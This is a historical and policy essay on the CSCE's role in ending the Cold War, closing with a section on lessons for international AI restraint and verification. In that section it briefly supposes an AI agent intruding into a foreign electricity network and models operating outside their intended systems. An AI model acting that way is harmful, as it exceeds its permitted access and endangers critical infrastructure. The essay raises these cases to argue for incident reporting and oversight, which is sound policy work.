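The historian Oliver Bange argues that human rights and military confidence-building were parts of one bargain in the CSCE. As Pap summarizes his chapter, Soviet leaders under Gorbachev made human-rights concessions to get what they wanted in the military talks. The Stasi regarded this as a "sell-out", because Moscow was gaining security from NATO's armies by making communist governments less secure against their own citizens.

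Soviet leaders certainly traded some human-rights concessions for military talks. In Madrid, they accepted new human-rights commitments in order to get the Stockholm conference. In written answers to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the State Department reported that the Soviets had agreed to expert meetings on human rights only as a "quid pro quo" for meetings on security. After Stockholm, the Soviets wanted further military talks, and the Americans wanted to make the same kind of trade again. Barry wrote that any such talks had to come with progress in other areas. The Vienna meeting ended in January 1989 with a package that contained the most detailed human-rights commitments so far and authorized new talks on confidence-building and conventional forces.

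Gorbachev agreed to release Orlov on 22 September 1986, the day diplomats finished the Stockholm Document, but the shared date is weak evidence that the two were linked. Chernyaev's notes show that Gorbachev agreed to the release to secure the Reykjavik summit, so he was bargaining with Washington outside the CSCE.

It is also unclear how much Gorbachev thought he was giving up. By 1988 he and his allies already wanted some of the changes that Western delegates were demanding, so agreeing to those changes in return for something else was not much of a concession. The Stasi's word fits East Germany better, since its leaders did not want to reform.

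American legislators had the opposite worry. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired the commission, feared that success in Stockholm would push human rights aside. He pointed out that 41 Helsinki monitors would still be in prison after Orlov's release. He had some reason to worry, since Stockholm had produced an agreement while the expert meetings on human rights and human contacts had failed. But if Bange is right, Soviet interest in the military talks gave Western governments something to bargain with, and a CSCE devoted to human rights alone would have achieved less.

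Human rights diplomacy probably depended more on the military negotiations than the reverse. NATO wanted earlier warning of an attack whether or not the Soviet Union released dissidents, so the military measures could have existed without Principle VII's human rights commitments. It is harder to see why Brezhnev's or Andropov's diplomats would have kept returning to meetings where others denounced them if they had no hope of gains on security.

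### The two tracks side by side

| | Human-rights promises | Confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|
| First clear effects | 1976, when activists began to cite them | 1987, when the Stockholm rules took effect |
| How they worked | Violations cost a government standing and gave critics a common text | Notice and inspection made surprise attack harder to prepare in secret |
| Who could use them | Citizens, activists, journalists and governments | Governments and their military officers |
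| How a violation became visible | Reports from victims and monitors | Satellites, observers and inspectors |
| Outcomes they could most plausibly affect | The fall of the East European governments and the choice of their successors | Soviet retrenchment and the settlement of 1990 |

Confidence-building had clearer rules than human rights and a better record of compliance. Whether an exercise had 13,000 troops was a factual question, but governments could argue for years about whether a prisoner was a dissident or a criminal. Governments also risked much less by complying with the military rules, because announcing maneuvers gives up some secrecy, while a party that lets its critics organize may lose power. The better record therefore does not show that confidence-building had the larger effect.

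Inspections also started late. By the time the first inspectors reached Minsk, Gorbachev had been in office for more than two years and had already stopped demanding limits on Reagan's missile shield as a condition of the missile treaty. Confidence-building may have made the troop cuts of December 1988 seem safer, since Soviet officers could now visit NATO's exercises and judge their purpose. No Soviet document cited in this debate shows that the officers' reports influenced the decision. There is a stronger case that confidence-building contributed to the settlement of 1990, because the limits on conventional forces needed inspection to be credible and negotiators had by then spent years working out how to do it.

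Confidence-building had little direct bearing on the revolutions of 1989. The Stockholm Document did not restrict the police, and citizens could not invoke a rule about tank numbers against a censor or a border guard. Its section on the use of force was more relevant to them, because the states promised not to use force against any other state, including their allies. This contradicted the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in socialist countries. Barry considered the promise a Western success but had little faith in such general commitments. The Soviet Union had signed similar words in 1975 but still prepared to send troops into Poland five years later.

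## Did the CSCE make the ending faster or more peaceful?

Even if the CSCE did not cause the end of the Cold War, it could have changed how the Cold War ended. Michael Cotey Morgan takes roughly this position in a January 2020 H-Diplo roundtable, reposted by Diplomatizzando. He concedes that without the CSCE, Gorbachev "might well have implemented the same policies". The Final Act was only a piece of paper, and Gorbachev could have ignored it. But Morgan holds that it affected how quickly and in what way the Soviet order in Europe collapsed, and that it supplied the principles for the settlement that followed.

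### Morgan and Niedhart

Gottfried Niedhart thinks Morgan overrates the Final Act. Morgan's book describes it as a decisive Western victory, which Niedhart considers inappropriate "triumphalism". He calls the Final Act "a catalyst rather than an initiation" because Western governments had worked out their strategy of changing the East through contact before the conference opened. Morgan also writes that the Final Act shaped the imaginations of Soviet-bloc leaders, and Niedhart asks whether these leaders included Ceaușescu and Honecker.

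Niedhart concedes part of Morgan's claim by using the word "catalyst", since a catalyst speeds up a reaction that is already possible without it. Bloed, in *Michael Cotey Morgan, The Final Act*, also calls the Final Act a catalyst and counts it among many causes of the fall of the Berlin Wall. Niedhart and Morgan disagree mostly about how much the Final Act added to the effects of Soviet economic weakness and West German money.

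Morgan's concession complicates his own argument. If Gorbachev would have followed the same policies without the CSCE, it must have changed the pace in some other way. It could have helped him overcome opponents sooner, as it did when Soviet diplomats cited the Vienna commitments on travel. It could also have influenced people outside Moscow whose decisions he did not control. Nobody can say how many months this saved, but in some episodes one can compare the CSCE's influence with the other pressures on the decision-makers.

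### The right to leave

The CSCE states adopted the Vienna concluding document on 15 January 1989. In the Final Act they had said only that they would make travel easier, which the Eastern bloc governments did not want to do, according to *Immutability, Inviolability, Permeability* (Bencsik 2025). In Vienna they promised to respect everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. Any restriction had to be based in law, consistent with the state's international obligations and exceptional. This moved the burden of proof from applicants, who had previously had to justify leaving, to the government.

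The document also gave governments a way to pursue individual cases between conferences, which became known as the Vienna Mechanism. One state could ask another about a case and expect an answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the asking state could request a meeting, inform all the other states and raise the matter at the next CSCE conference, but it still had no power to punish the other state.

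André Erdős, who led the Hungarian delegation, said the CSCE agreements had no legal force but carried almost as much weight morally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises* (1989), the Hungarian and Polish delegations formed a liberal front in the Eastern bloc's weekly meetings, while the East Germans found freedom of travel the hardest proposal to accept. Hungary had practical reasons for its position. It wanted Western business, and visa procedures and travel restrictions slowed trade. It also wanted the CSCE to protect national minorities, but found no support for this when Warsaw Pact officials met in Sofia in January 1988 (Tóth and Kaszás, *Chronology 1988–1989*).

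Hungary gave its citizens a general right to travel on 1 January 1988, a year before the Vienna document, so the document did not open Hungary's borders to Hungarians. It did give reformers a standard for revising the remaining rules.

In East Germany, which had much more to change, the party newspaper printed the whole Vienna document, but the government kept a travel decree it had issued six weeks earlier. The decree gave nobody a right to a passport, as Hofmann (1990) explains in *Völkerrechtliche Aspekte der Übersiedlung von Bürgern der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik über Drittländer*. East Germans could make private trips to the West only to see certain close relatives on occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and could emigrate only on humanitarian grounds. By Hofmann's figures, almost 350,000 people moved to West Germany in 1989, but only about 100,000 did so under the official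 rules. The Stasi arrested fewer would-be emigrants after Vienna, but most of those who left did not wait for officials to comply with the document.

### Hungary lets the East Germans go

Many of them could leave because Hungary had taken down its border fence. Hungary had reasons for doing so that were unrelated to the CSCE. Nagy, in *Das Paneuropäische Picknick und die Grenzöffnung am 11. September 1989*, describes an electric alarm system, built between 1965 and 1971, that broke down more and more often. The Soviet Union had stopped producing it, so Hungary had to buy rustproof wire from the West with scarce hard currency. The interior minister said publicly in August 1988 that it was time to remove the installations. The party leadership agreed in February 1989, and work officially began on 2 May.

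Some East Germans vacationing in Hungary slipped across to Austria, and others took refuge in the West German embassy in Budapest. In early August Hungary's foreign minister, Gyula Horn, and his deputy, László Kovács, considered what to do. Kovács later told the Los Angeles Times for *The Curtain Rises* that between 1,000 and 2,000 East Germans were waiting in Budapest, and that the ministry estimated another 10,000 were elsewhere in the country. He said that sending them back would have contradicted Hungary's ideas about human rights and was technically impossible anyway.

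A 1969 protocol with East Germany, which the two governments had meant to keep unpublished, stood in the way. In it, Hungary had promised not to let East Germans travel on to countries for which their papers were not valid. Canceling the protocol would have taken months, so legal experts at the ministry suggested suspending it on the ground that conditions had changed since 1969. The Hungarian government made the decision unanimously on 7 September, and Kovács informed the East German ambassador the next day. On 10 September the official news agency announced that the East Germans could leave for any country willing "to let them through or receive them" (The Harvard Crimson, *Hungary Opens Gate for E. Germans*).

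Hungary's main legal argument was that conditions had changed, rather than its CSCE commitments, which were only politically binding and could not override a treaty. Hungary also cited the United Nations refugee convention, which it had joined in March, but Hofmann thinks few of the East Germans were legally refugees.

Hofmann also doubts the argument from changed conditions, because Hungary had opened the border itself and a state can hardly escape a treaty by pointing to a change it made. He thinks Hungary had a better argument in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that had bound both countries since 1976. It gives everyone, including foreigners, the right to leave any country. When two treaties between the same states conflict, the later one normally prevails, so by his reasoning Hungary no longer had to obey the 1969 protocol and had a duty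 to let the East Germans go. He mentions the CSCE only as background to Hungary's new policy on travel, and says nobody outside the government can judge how far such considerations influenced it.

Some evidence suggests that CSCE commitments influenced Hungary's decision not to send East Germans home in the summer of 1989. The Hungarian parliament was revising its travel laws at the time to match the Vienna document, and it passed the new laws on 26 September. Sending thousands of East Germans back during that revision would have embarrassed the government. But Hungarian diplomats had argued for the document's travel provisions in Vienna because their government already wanted a more open border, so the document was at least partly a product of the policy it is supposed to have encouraged.

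East German officials had a different explanation. In *Letter from GDR Ambassador to Hungary, Gerd Vehres, to Foreign Minister*, Vehres (1989) blamed West Germany for using Hungary's economic weakness to pressure its leaders. Horn and the prime minister, Miklós Németh, had met Chancellor Helmut Kohl near Bonn on 25 August. In Genscher's record, *Vermerk des Bundesministers Genscher über das Gespräch des Bundeskanzlers Kohl* (1989), Németh says that his party was fiercely divided and that opposition parties blamed it for the whole state of the country. A government in this position needed West German support and could not risk an ugly confrontation at home.

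Rezső Nyers, the party leader, told Vehres that Hungary had fallen into a political trap and could choose only between bad and worse. He promised that the measure would be temporary and that Hungary would then return to the old agreement. He did not sound proud of keeping a commitment. But Nyers was trying to calm an angry ally, while Kovács was talking to an American reporter after the Berlin Wall had opened and had good reason to sound principled. Both men were probably telling part of the truth.

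Soviet policy mattered more than any of this. East Germany's foreign minister asked for a meeting of Warsaw Pact foreign ministers to deal with Hungary, and the East German leadership discussed the request on 5 September (Herger's transcript, *SED Politburo Session*, 1989). Soviet officials had been reluctant, partly because Poland and Hungary would disagree, and Shevardnadze turned the request down. If Moscow had strongly opposed letting the East Germans leave, Hungary would have found it very hard to do so, whatever it had signed in Vienna. With Moscow's tolerance, Hungary might well have let them go even without the Vienna document, since it could neither keep them nor send them back.

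The decision accelerated events. Nearly 14,000 East Germans crossed into Austria in the first five days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungarian Liberal Rejects East Bloc Criticism*. By the end of October more than 50,000 had reached West Germany through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. On 3 November East Germany agreed to let its citizens leave through Czechoslovakia, and more than 30,000 did so within days. On 9 November it opened its own border. CSCE norms probably deserve a small share of the credit for this speed, mainly because they made refusing to let the East Germans leave look worse to a Hungarian government that wanted to be accepted in the West.

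### Why was there so little violence?

Some historians accept that communism fell because its economy failed and its citizens rejected it, but point out that it could have fallen much more violently. They argue that by 1989 the CSCE had given Europe common norms that favored peaceful change. They also argue that it gave reform movements legitimacy and that its military talks prepared the way for orderly disarmament.

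Disarmament came too late to explain what happened in 1989, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed their treaty on conventional forces a year after the revolutions. The Stockholm rules were in place earlier, but they did not bind the police.

The simpler explanation is that Moscow refused to use force, and Helsinki was only part of the reason. This explains why Soviet troops did not intervene in 1989 as they had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but not why the East European governments, apart from Romania's, made so little use of their own soldiers and police.

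East Germany is the best case to examine because its leaders had considered using violence. In June 1989, less than five months after they accepted the Vienna document, their parliament publicly endorsed the crackdown in Beijing. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past security forces that had prepared to stop them, and nobody gave the order to attack. It is hard to believe that respect for a CSCE text decided the matter, because the crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected, Soviet troops would not help, and the country depended on Western credit. Yet Stasi officers had been writing since the spring about the damage arrests would do to their state abroad, and they cited the Vienna document among other concerns. The CSCE may have made some of the people who would have had to organize a massacre more worried about its consequences for the state.

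Yugoslavia shows that the norms could do little on their own. It had signed the Final Act, hosted the first follow-up meeting and accepted the Vienna document, but war broke out there in June 1991. Because it had never depended on Soviet troops, Gorbachev's restraint could not protect it either. Yugoslav leaders had armed followers and rival claims to territory, and many of them thought they could win by fighting, while the people in charge of the weapons in most of Eastern Europe in 1989 did not.

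The CSCE probably helped more with the negotiations that followed rulers' decisions not to shoot than with the decisions themselves. An opposition that asks a government to honor rights it has already accepted on paper, as Charter 77 did, is easier to negotiate with than one that wants revenge. But negotiations also went well in Poland and Hungary in 1989, where the opposition owed less to Helsinki than Charter 77 did.

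Speed and peacefulness did not always go together. The rapid collapse of one government after another in 1989 gave hard-liners little time to organize. The Soviet collapse was quick too, but Vladislav Zubok points out that it left people in most of the new states without basic economic security or physical safety. If the CSCE made Gorbachev bolder, it may have hastened the end of communist rule in Moscow without making it safer.

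### German unification

CSCE principles came up more directly in the 1990 negotiations on Germany. One relevant clause of the Final Act allowed frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement, and another recognized every state's right to belong to an alliance or stay out of one.

For months Gorbachev resisted letting a united Germany join NATO. At a summit in Washington on 31 May, President Bush argued to him that the Final Act allowed all states to choose their own alliances, so Germany should be able to as well. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of some of his advisers. Three days later Bush announced that he and Gorbachev both considered alliance membership a matter for the Germans to decide, in accordance with the Final Act. Gorbachev accepted a united Germany's membership in NATO when he met Kohl in July.

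A CSCE principle rarely figured so plainly in a major concession. But the clause was fifteen years old, and it had not stopped Gorbachev from refusing in the spring. His position had weakened since then. In March, East German voters had mostly backed parties that wanted rapid unification. The Soviet Union was running out of hard currency and had asked Bonn for help, and Niedhart says the negotiations ended up as "a matter of cash". The West German government guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks that summer. In September Kohl agreed to pay another 12 billion, plus an interest-free credit of 3 billion, largely to cover the cost of keeping Soviet troops in Germany for a few more years and housing them at home afterward.

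In the roundtable that Jervis introduced, James Goldgeier quotes Robert Blackwill, who handled Europe on Bush's National Security Council staff, as calling the settlement a product of "U.S.-directed policy". Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked for Blackwill, object that this leaves out what others contributed. On either view, the person who quoted the Final Act to Gorbachev was an American president with an alliance behind him.

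Gorbachev gave way mostly because of money and power. The Final Act helped him do so with some dignity, because he could say that he had recognized a right the Soviet Union had accepted in 1975. This may have spared him weeks of argument about a formula, though it did little to reassure his critics in Moscow.

The Final Act's clause on frontiers mattered mainly because it did not declare Europe's borders permanent, as Soviet leaders had originally wanted. If it had, opponents of German unification in Moscow and elsewhere could have quoted it against Kohl. A determined West German government would probably have found a way around this, but it would have had to argue for changing the agreed rules as well as the borders.

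### The Charter of Paris

Gorbachev also wanted a CSCE summit, the first since 1975. According to Morgan, he hoped to negotiate a major agreement on the future of Europe and regain some control over German unification. The CSCE was also useful to NATO leaders, who proposed in July 1990 to give it permanent institutions. This made it easier for Gorbachev to tell his colleagues that NATO would not be the only organization looking after European security.

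Diplomats drafted the Charter of Paris for a New Europe that summer and autumn, and leaders signed it on 21 November. Germany had already unified on 3 October, so Gorbachev got his agreement too late to influence unification. The signatories declared that the era of confrontation in Europe had ended. They reaffirmed the ten principles of the Final Act and committed themselves to democracy as the only system of government, to free elections and to market economies. They also set up a secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention center in Vienna and an office for free elections in Warsaw, and agreed that their foreign ministers would meet at least once a year. Like the Final Act, the Charter was politically binding but not a treaty.

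Morgan calls the Charter the closest thing the Cold War had to a final peace treaty, and it is his best evidence that the CSCE saved time. The Geneva negotiators had needed almost two years to produce the Final Act and had argued fiercely over fundamental questions. In 1990 the chief American negotiator, John Maresca, found broad agreement on the basic concepts, and the drafters could start from a text that every government present had already accepted. Agreement was easier partly because communists no longer ruled most of Eastern Europe. Without the Final Act, the new governments would probably have signed something similar, but they would have had to work out the wording and decide who should take part while the Soviet Union was falling apart.

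The institutions were much weaker than Gorbachev had wanted. James Cameron, another contributor to the H-Diplo roundtable, writes that Gorbachev hoped the CSCE would replace the two alliances or at least stand above them. The United States would not accept any limit on NATO's freedom of action, and Boris Yeltsin also failed to advance the idea in the 1990s. The CSCE therefore could not enforce its principles for the new Europe. Soviet forces killed civilians in Vilnius less than two months after the Charter of Paris was signed.

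Bloed observes that Russia's war against Ukraine has violated virtually all of the Final Act's basic principles. Yet Russia had cited the Act in the preamble of a draft treaty it proposed to the United States in December 2021, two months before the full-scale invasion.

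## What can a slow-working forum achieve for AI restraint?

Diplomats took about 32 months to move from the first preparatory talks of the CSCE to the Final Act, and another eleven years to agree on inspections that host governments could not refuse. Some people hope that a standing forum could produce AI restraint, meaning deliberate limits by states or companies on developing or using the most capable AI systems. Whether it can do so depends partly on how much AI changes during the negotiations.

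### Thirty-two months

Computing power is one rough measure of that change. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow roughly twelvefold in 32 months.

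This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because growth in computing power may slow further. Epoch AI puts that growth at 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Twelve times the computing power also would not make AI twelve times as capable or dangerous.

| Interval | Length | Rise in computing power sold per quarter, if it doubles every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Final Act to the founding of the Moscow Helsinki Group | 9 months | 2 times |
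| Stockholm Document to the first inspection | 11 months | 2.3 times |
| Preparatory talks to the Final Act | 32 months | 12 times |
| Opening of the Stockholm conference to its final document | 32 months | 12 times |
| Final Act to the Stockholm Document | 11 years | More than 20,000 times |

Chip sales are unlikely to grow 20,000-fold. The table also shows that some of the CSCE's effects came quickly. Dissidents were using the Final Act within nine months. The long intervals arose mostly because governments did not yet want an agreement. Once Gorbachev was ready to make concessions, diplomats finished the Stockholm Document within weeks and the 1987 missile treaty within ten months. Negotiators can therefore work fast enough to matter for AI once their leaders want an agreement, but they don't control when that happens.

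### What the AI forums have produced

Talks, declarations, working channels and limits are easy to confuse in a summit announcement. Officials can talk without agreeing on anything, and declare something without arranging to carry it out. They can use a working channel when an incident happens, while a limit stops somebody from building or using a system.

In San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this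 happened because China saw the talks as one way to stabilize the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, mainly because of who had staffed it.

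Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The analyst Paul Triolo had expected it to settle little more than basic terms, such as which models count as "frontier" models, meaning the most capable of their time (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes their separate summaries,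 and the Chinese one adds that AI must stay under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Nine days later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Public statements also left unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

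The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give them all the same evidence. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His deadline would give 193 states less than half the time that 35 states took to negotiate the Helsinki Final Act.

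Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

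| Forum | Talks | Declarations | Working channel | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, 2023–24 | One round, in Geneva | Human control over nuclear use | None | None |
| US–China, since May 2026 | First round in September, next due by November | Human control of AI; human involvement in military decisions | Incident channel agreed, details unpublished | None |
| United Nations and the Barbados summit | Global Dialogue | Call to Action, mainly for investment in poorer countries | None; the scientific panel supplies evidence | None |
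| Paris Call | Not a standing negotiation | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts promised | None |

The Final Act didn't limit any army either, so the empty column on limits doesn't by itself make these forums worse than the CSCE was in 1975. But their texts make them look weaker. The Final Act was a long document that all 35 governments had approved word by word and promised to publish. The United States and China summarized their September agreement separately, and the public knows the Shenzhen pledge largely from a television interview with Bessent.

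### Who would cite the text?

Thomas's argument starts with citizens who compare a government's conduct with its promises. In democratic countries, engineers, outside testers, journalists and legislators could hold a company or a ministry to its published promises about AI, and would risk their jobs or a lawsuit rather than a labor camp. Critics in China would risk more. Chinese experts do argue publicly for working with the Americans on AI safety. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) is one example, but it supported a dialogue that the Chinese government had already agreed to.

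These people would need wording specific enough to hold a government to. East Germans who wanted to leave could quote a promise to decide their applications as quickly as possible. But Bessent described the Shenzhen pledge in at least two ways in the same interview, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that a human should be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". Suppose an AI system picks a target for a small strike and an officer approves it after looking at the screen for three seconds. The narrower version of the pledge doesn't cover small strikes, and the broader one was met because a human was involved, so a critic could not show that anyone had broken the pledge.

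A narrower promise would be more useful. Developers might agree, for example, to report within three days any case in which a model operated outside the systems its owners meant it to use. An engineer who knew of such a case could then ask for the report, and a journalist could ask why none had been filed.

People can monitor an agreement only if they can find out when it is broken. The Moscow Helsinki Group got its information from victims, who knew that the police had arrested them or refused them a visa. If an AI company skips a safety test, probably nobody outside the company will notice until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then. The people who could monitor an AI agreement are therefore mostly employees, and a clause protecting them from dismissal might matter more than another sentence about human control of AI.

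### Leaders who might use it

In 1989 Soviet diplomats got the Interior Ministry to issue travel permits by quoting a CSCE commitment that the Politburo had endorsed. An AI agreement could similarly help, for example, a minister who wanted models tested before release when colleagues wanted them released sooner. This would require a president or party leader who was at least willing to let the minister prevail.

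Trump does not seem to want such a text. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi might favor coordination whether or not he worries about safety, because a country that is behind in a race gains if both sides slow down.

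Leaders change, however, and the Soviet Union did not have a leader with a use for the Final Act until ten years after it was signed. The Act was still in use then partly because the signatories had agreed in 1975 to meet again in 1977, and because no single government could shut the process down. The Geneva channel on AI had only two members and met only once. Its successor has so far depended on frequent summits between Trump and Xi. At their third meeting of the year, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A forum meant to help some future leader has to outlast the present ones, and it would be more likely to do so with career officials, a fixed date for the next meeting and a few more member states.

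### What would compliance pay?

Selvage argues that Moscow made concessions in Madrid because it wanted trade and a disarmament conference in return. In AI, the most valuable thing the United States could offer China is probably better chips. Under current rules, the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get with a license is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. The US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

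MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless want to keep chips out of the safety talks. They report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors tighter export controls, agrees. They also oppose using the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because Beijing would see the pressure as an indirect attempt to hold back its companies. Their worry is reasonable, since the Geneva talks did drift into trade disputes.

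But the Madrid bargain counts against keeping the subjects so separate. If governments get only information from the AI talks, they will take whatever advice they find useful and have no reason to accept a rule they dislike.

Linkage works best on a government that badly needs what it is being offered, as East Germany needed West German loans. China is in a far stronger position than East Germany was. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because the country is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If so, American chips are still useful in a bargain, but less so each year.

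Trade concessions could be another incentive. The AI dialogue already meets within the trade consultations, where the two governments have been working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and have extended a truce until 10 January 2027. A negotiator could add safety testing to such a package, as diplomats in Vienna combined human rights with troop talks. But many of those who would have to approve the deal see AI as more important than the trade gains.

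Smaller countries have less bargaining power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of processors for countries that lack computing power, and whoever paid for the pools could insist on safety rules. But the countries that need this help are not building the most capable systems. Companies may be a better target, because governments could refuse to buy from developers that don't let outsiders test their models.

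### From notice to inspection

Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the September agreement as confidence-building than as arms control. It has no means of enforcement or verification, and it would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. But it could help prevent a war that nobody wanted.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity supplier's network because someone gave it a careless instruction. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess the motive, as Western governments had to guess the purpose of Zapad-81. Washington could use the incident channel to explain that the agent had malfunctioned, list the addresses it was using and say by what time the company would shut it down. Chinese officials could then check the addresses and see whether the intrusion stopped on time.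 This would work only if the company had already told Washington and the two governments had agreed on how serious an incident must be before they report it.

The CSCE rules on military exercises went further, because states had to give notice beforehand. For AI, that would mean advance notice of a release or of a large training run, in which a developer builds a new model. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a start, but a government can share its testing methods without disclosing any results.

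| CSCE measure | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defining an exercise by troops and tanks | Defining a frontier model by computing power or test results | Better methods make a fixed threshold outdated |
| Advance notice | Notice of a large training run or release | Other states may not detect an undeclared one |
| Observers | Foreign specialists at safety tests | Tests can reveal commercial and military secrets |
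| Inspection without a right of refusal | Visits to data centers and checks on what the chips are doing | Counting chips does not reveal their purpose |

The second difficulty is serious because advance notice is of little use if other states can't detect activities that nobody announced. Satellites can find a large data center, as they could find an army on maneuvers, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is even harder to monitor because somebody can copy it onto a few disks. Most Chinese models are open source, and once people have downloaded one, no inspector can get it back. Inspection therefore looks more promising for chips and training than for what people do with a model afterwards.

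Inspection in Europe also took a political decision. After a decade of advance notice of military exercises, Gorbachev still had to overrule his chief of the General Staff to allow it. The earlier measures had given diplomats some experience, including a clear list of loopholes, and the CSCE provided a conference where they could write stricter measures. Anyone who expects incident alerts to lead to inspection of AI laboratories is counting on a similar decision.

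### Private developers

The governments that signed the Final Act commanded the armies and police it was supposed to restrain. By contrast, private companies build most of the leading American AI models, and they disagree about restraint. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September several executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation. Companies can join the Paris Call directly, but those that dislike its promises can stay out, as Google and Meta did.

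A determined government can overcome this. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the US government ordered the company three days later to restrict foreign access to both models, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still restricts the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order was meant to keep the technology from foreigners and did not slow its development. But the government interrupted the release of a leading model within days, so the obstacle to restraint in the United States is mostly a lack of political will.

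Private developers might make some rules easier to enforce, because they would have good reason to report rivals that break them. A company that spends months on safety tests loses customers to a rival that skips them, whereas governments in the Helsinki process lost nothing directly when another state jailed a dissident.

### Governments that know how Helsinki ended

Unlike Brezhnev in 1975, Chinese leaders know what human-rights promises can lead to, because they have had 35 years to study the Soviet collapse. Lonergan notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to its own regime and party. Beijing would almost certainly refuse any clause that protected whistleblowers or gave foreign activists access to Chinese laboratories.

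The Chinese government has less reason to fear rules about AI technology than human-rights commitments. A promise to test whether models can help terrorists make biological weapons does not give anyone a basis for organizing against the Communist Party, which has its own reasons to want AI systems under control. For such rules, the Stockholm Document is a better precedent than the Final Act's human-rights clauses, because Soviet leaders in 1986 understood what inspection involved and accepted it anyway.

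Much of the Helsinki effect would be unavailable to AI negotiators, because it depended on a government promising more than it meant to deliver. Negotiators who counted on that happening again would be relying on the other side to misread its own interests. American officials who dislike constraints will read a draft just as suspiciously as Chinese officials will.

### Advice, alerts or limits

MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with modest technical exchange. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a few specific risks: AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would make its actions conditional on the other's, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear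 weapons, since in their view each government already wanted human control and the two negotiated only when and in what context to announce it.

This approach needs very little trust and could begin at once. It also suits problems that each country wants to solve whatever the other does, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. But it can do little about the speed of development. A government that would slow down only if its rival did needs the kind of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander exclude. They allow that red lines might come after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust, but in Europe that took more than a decade.

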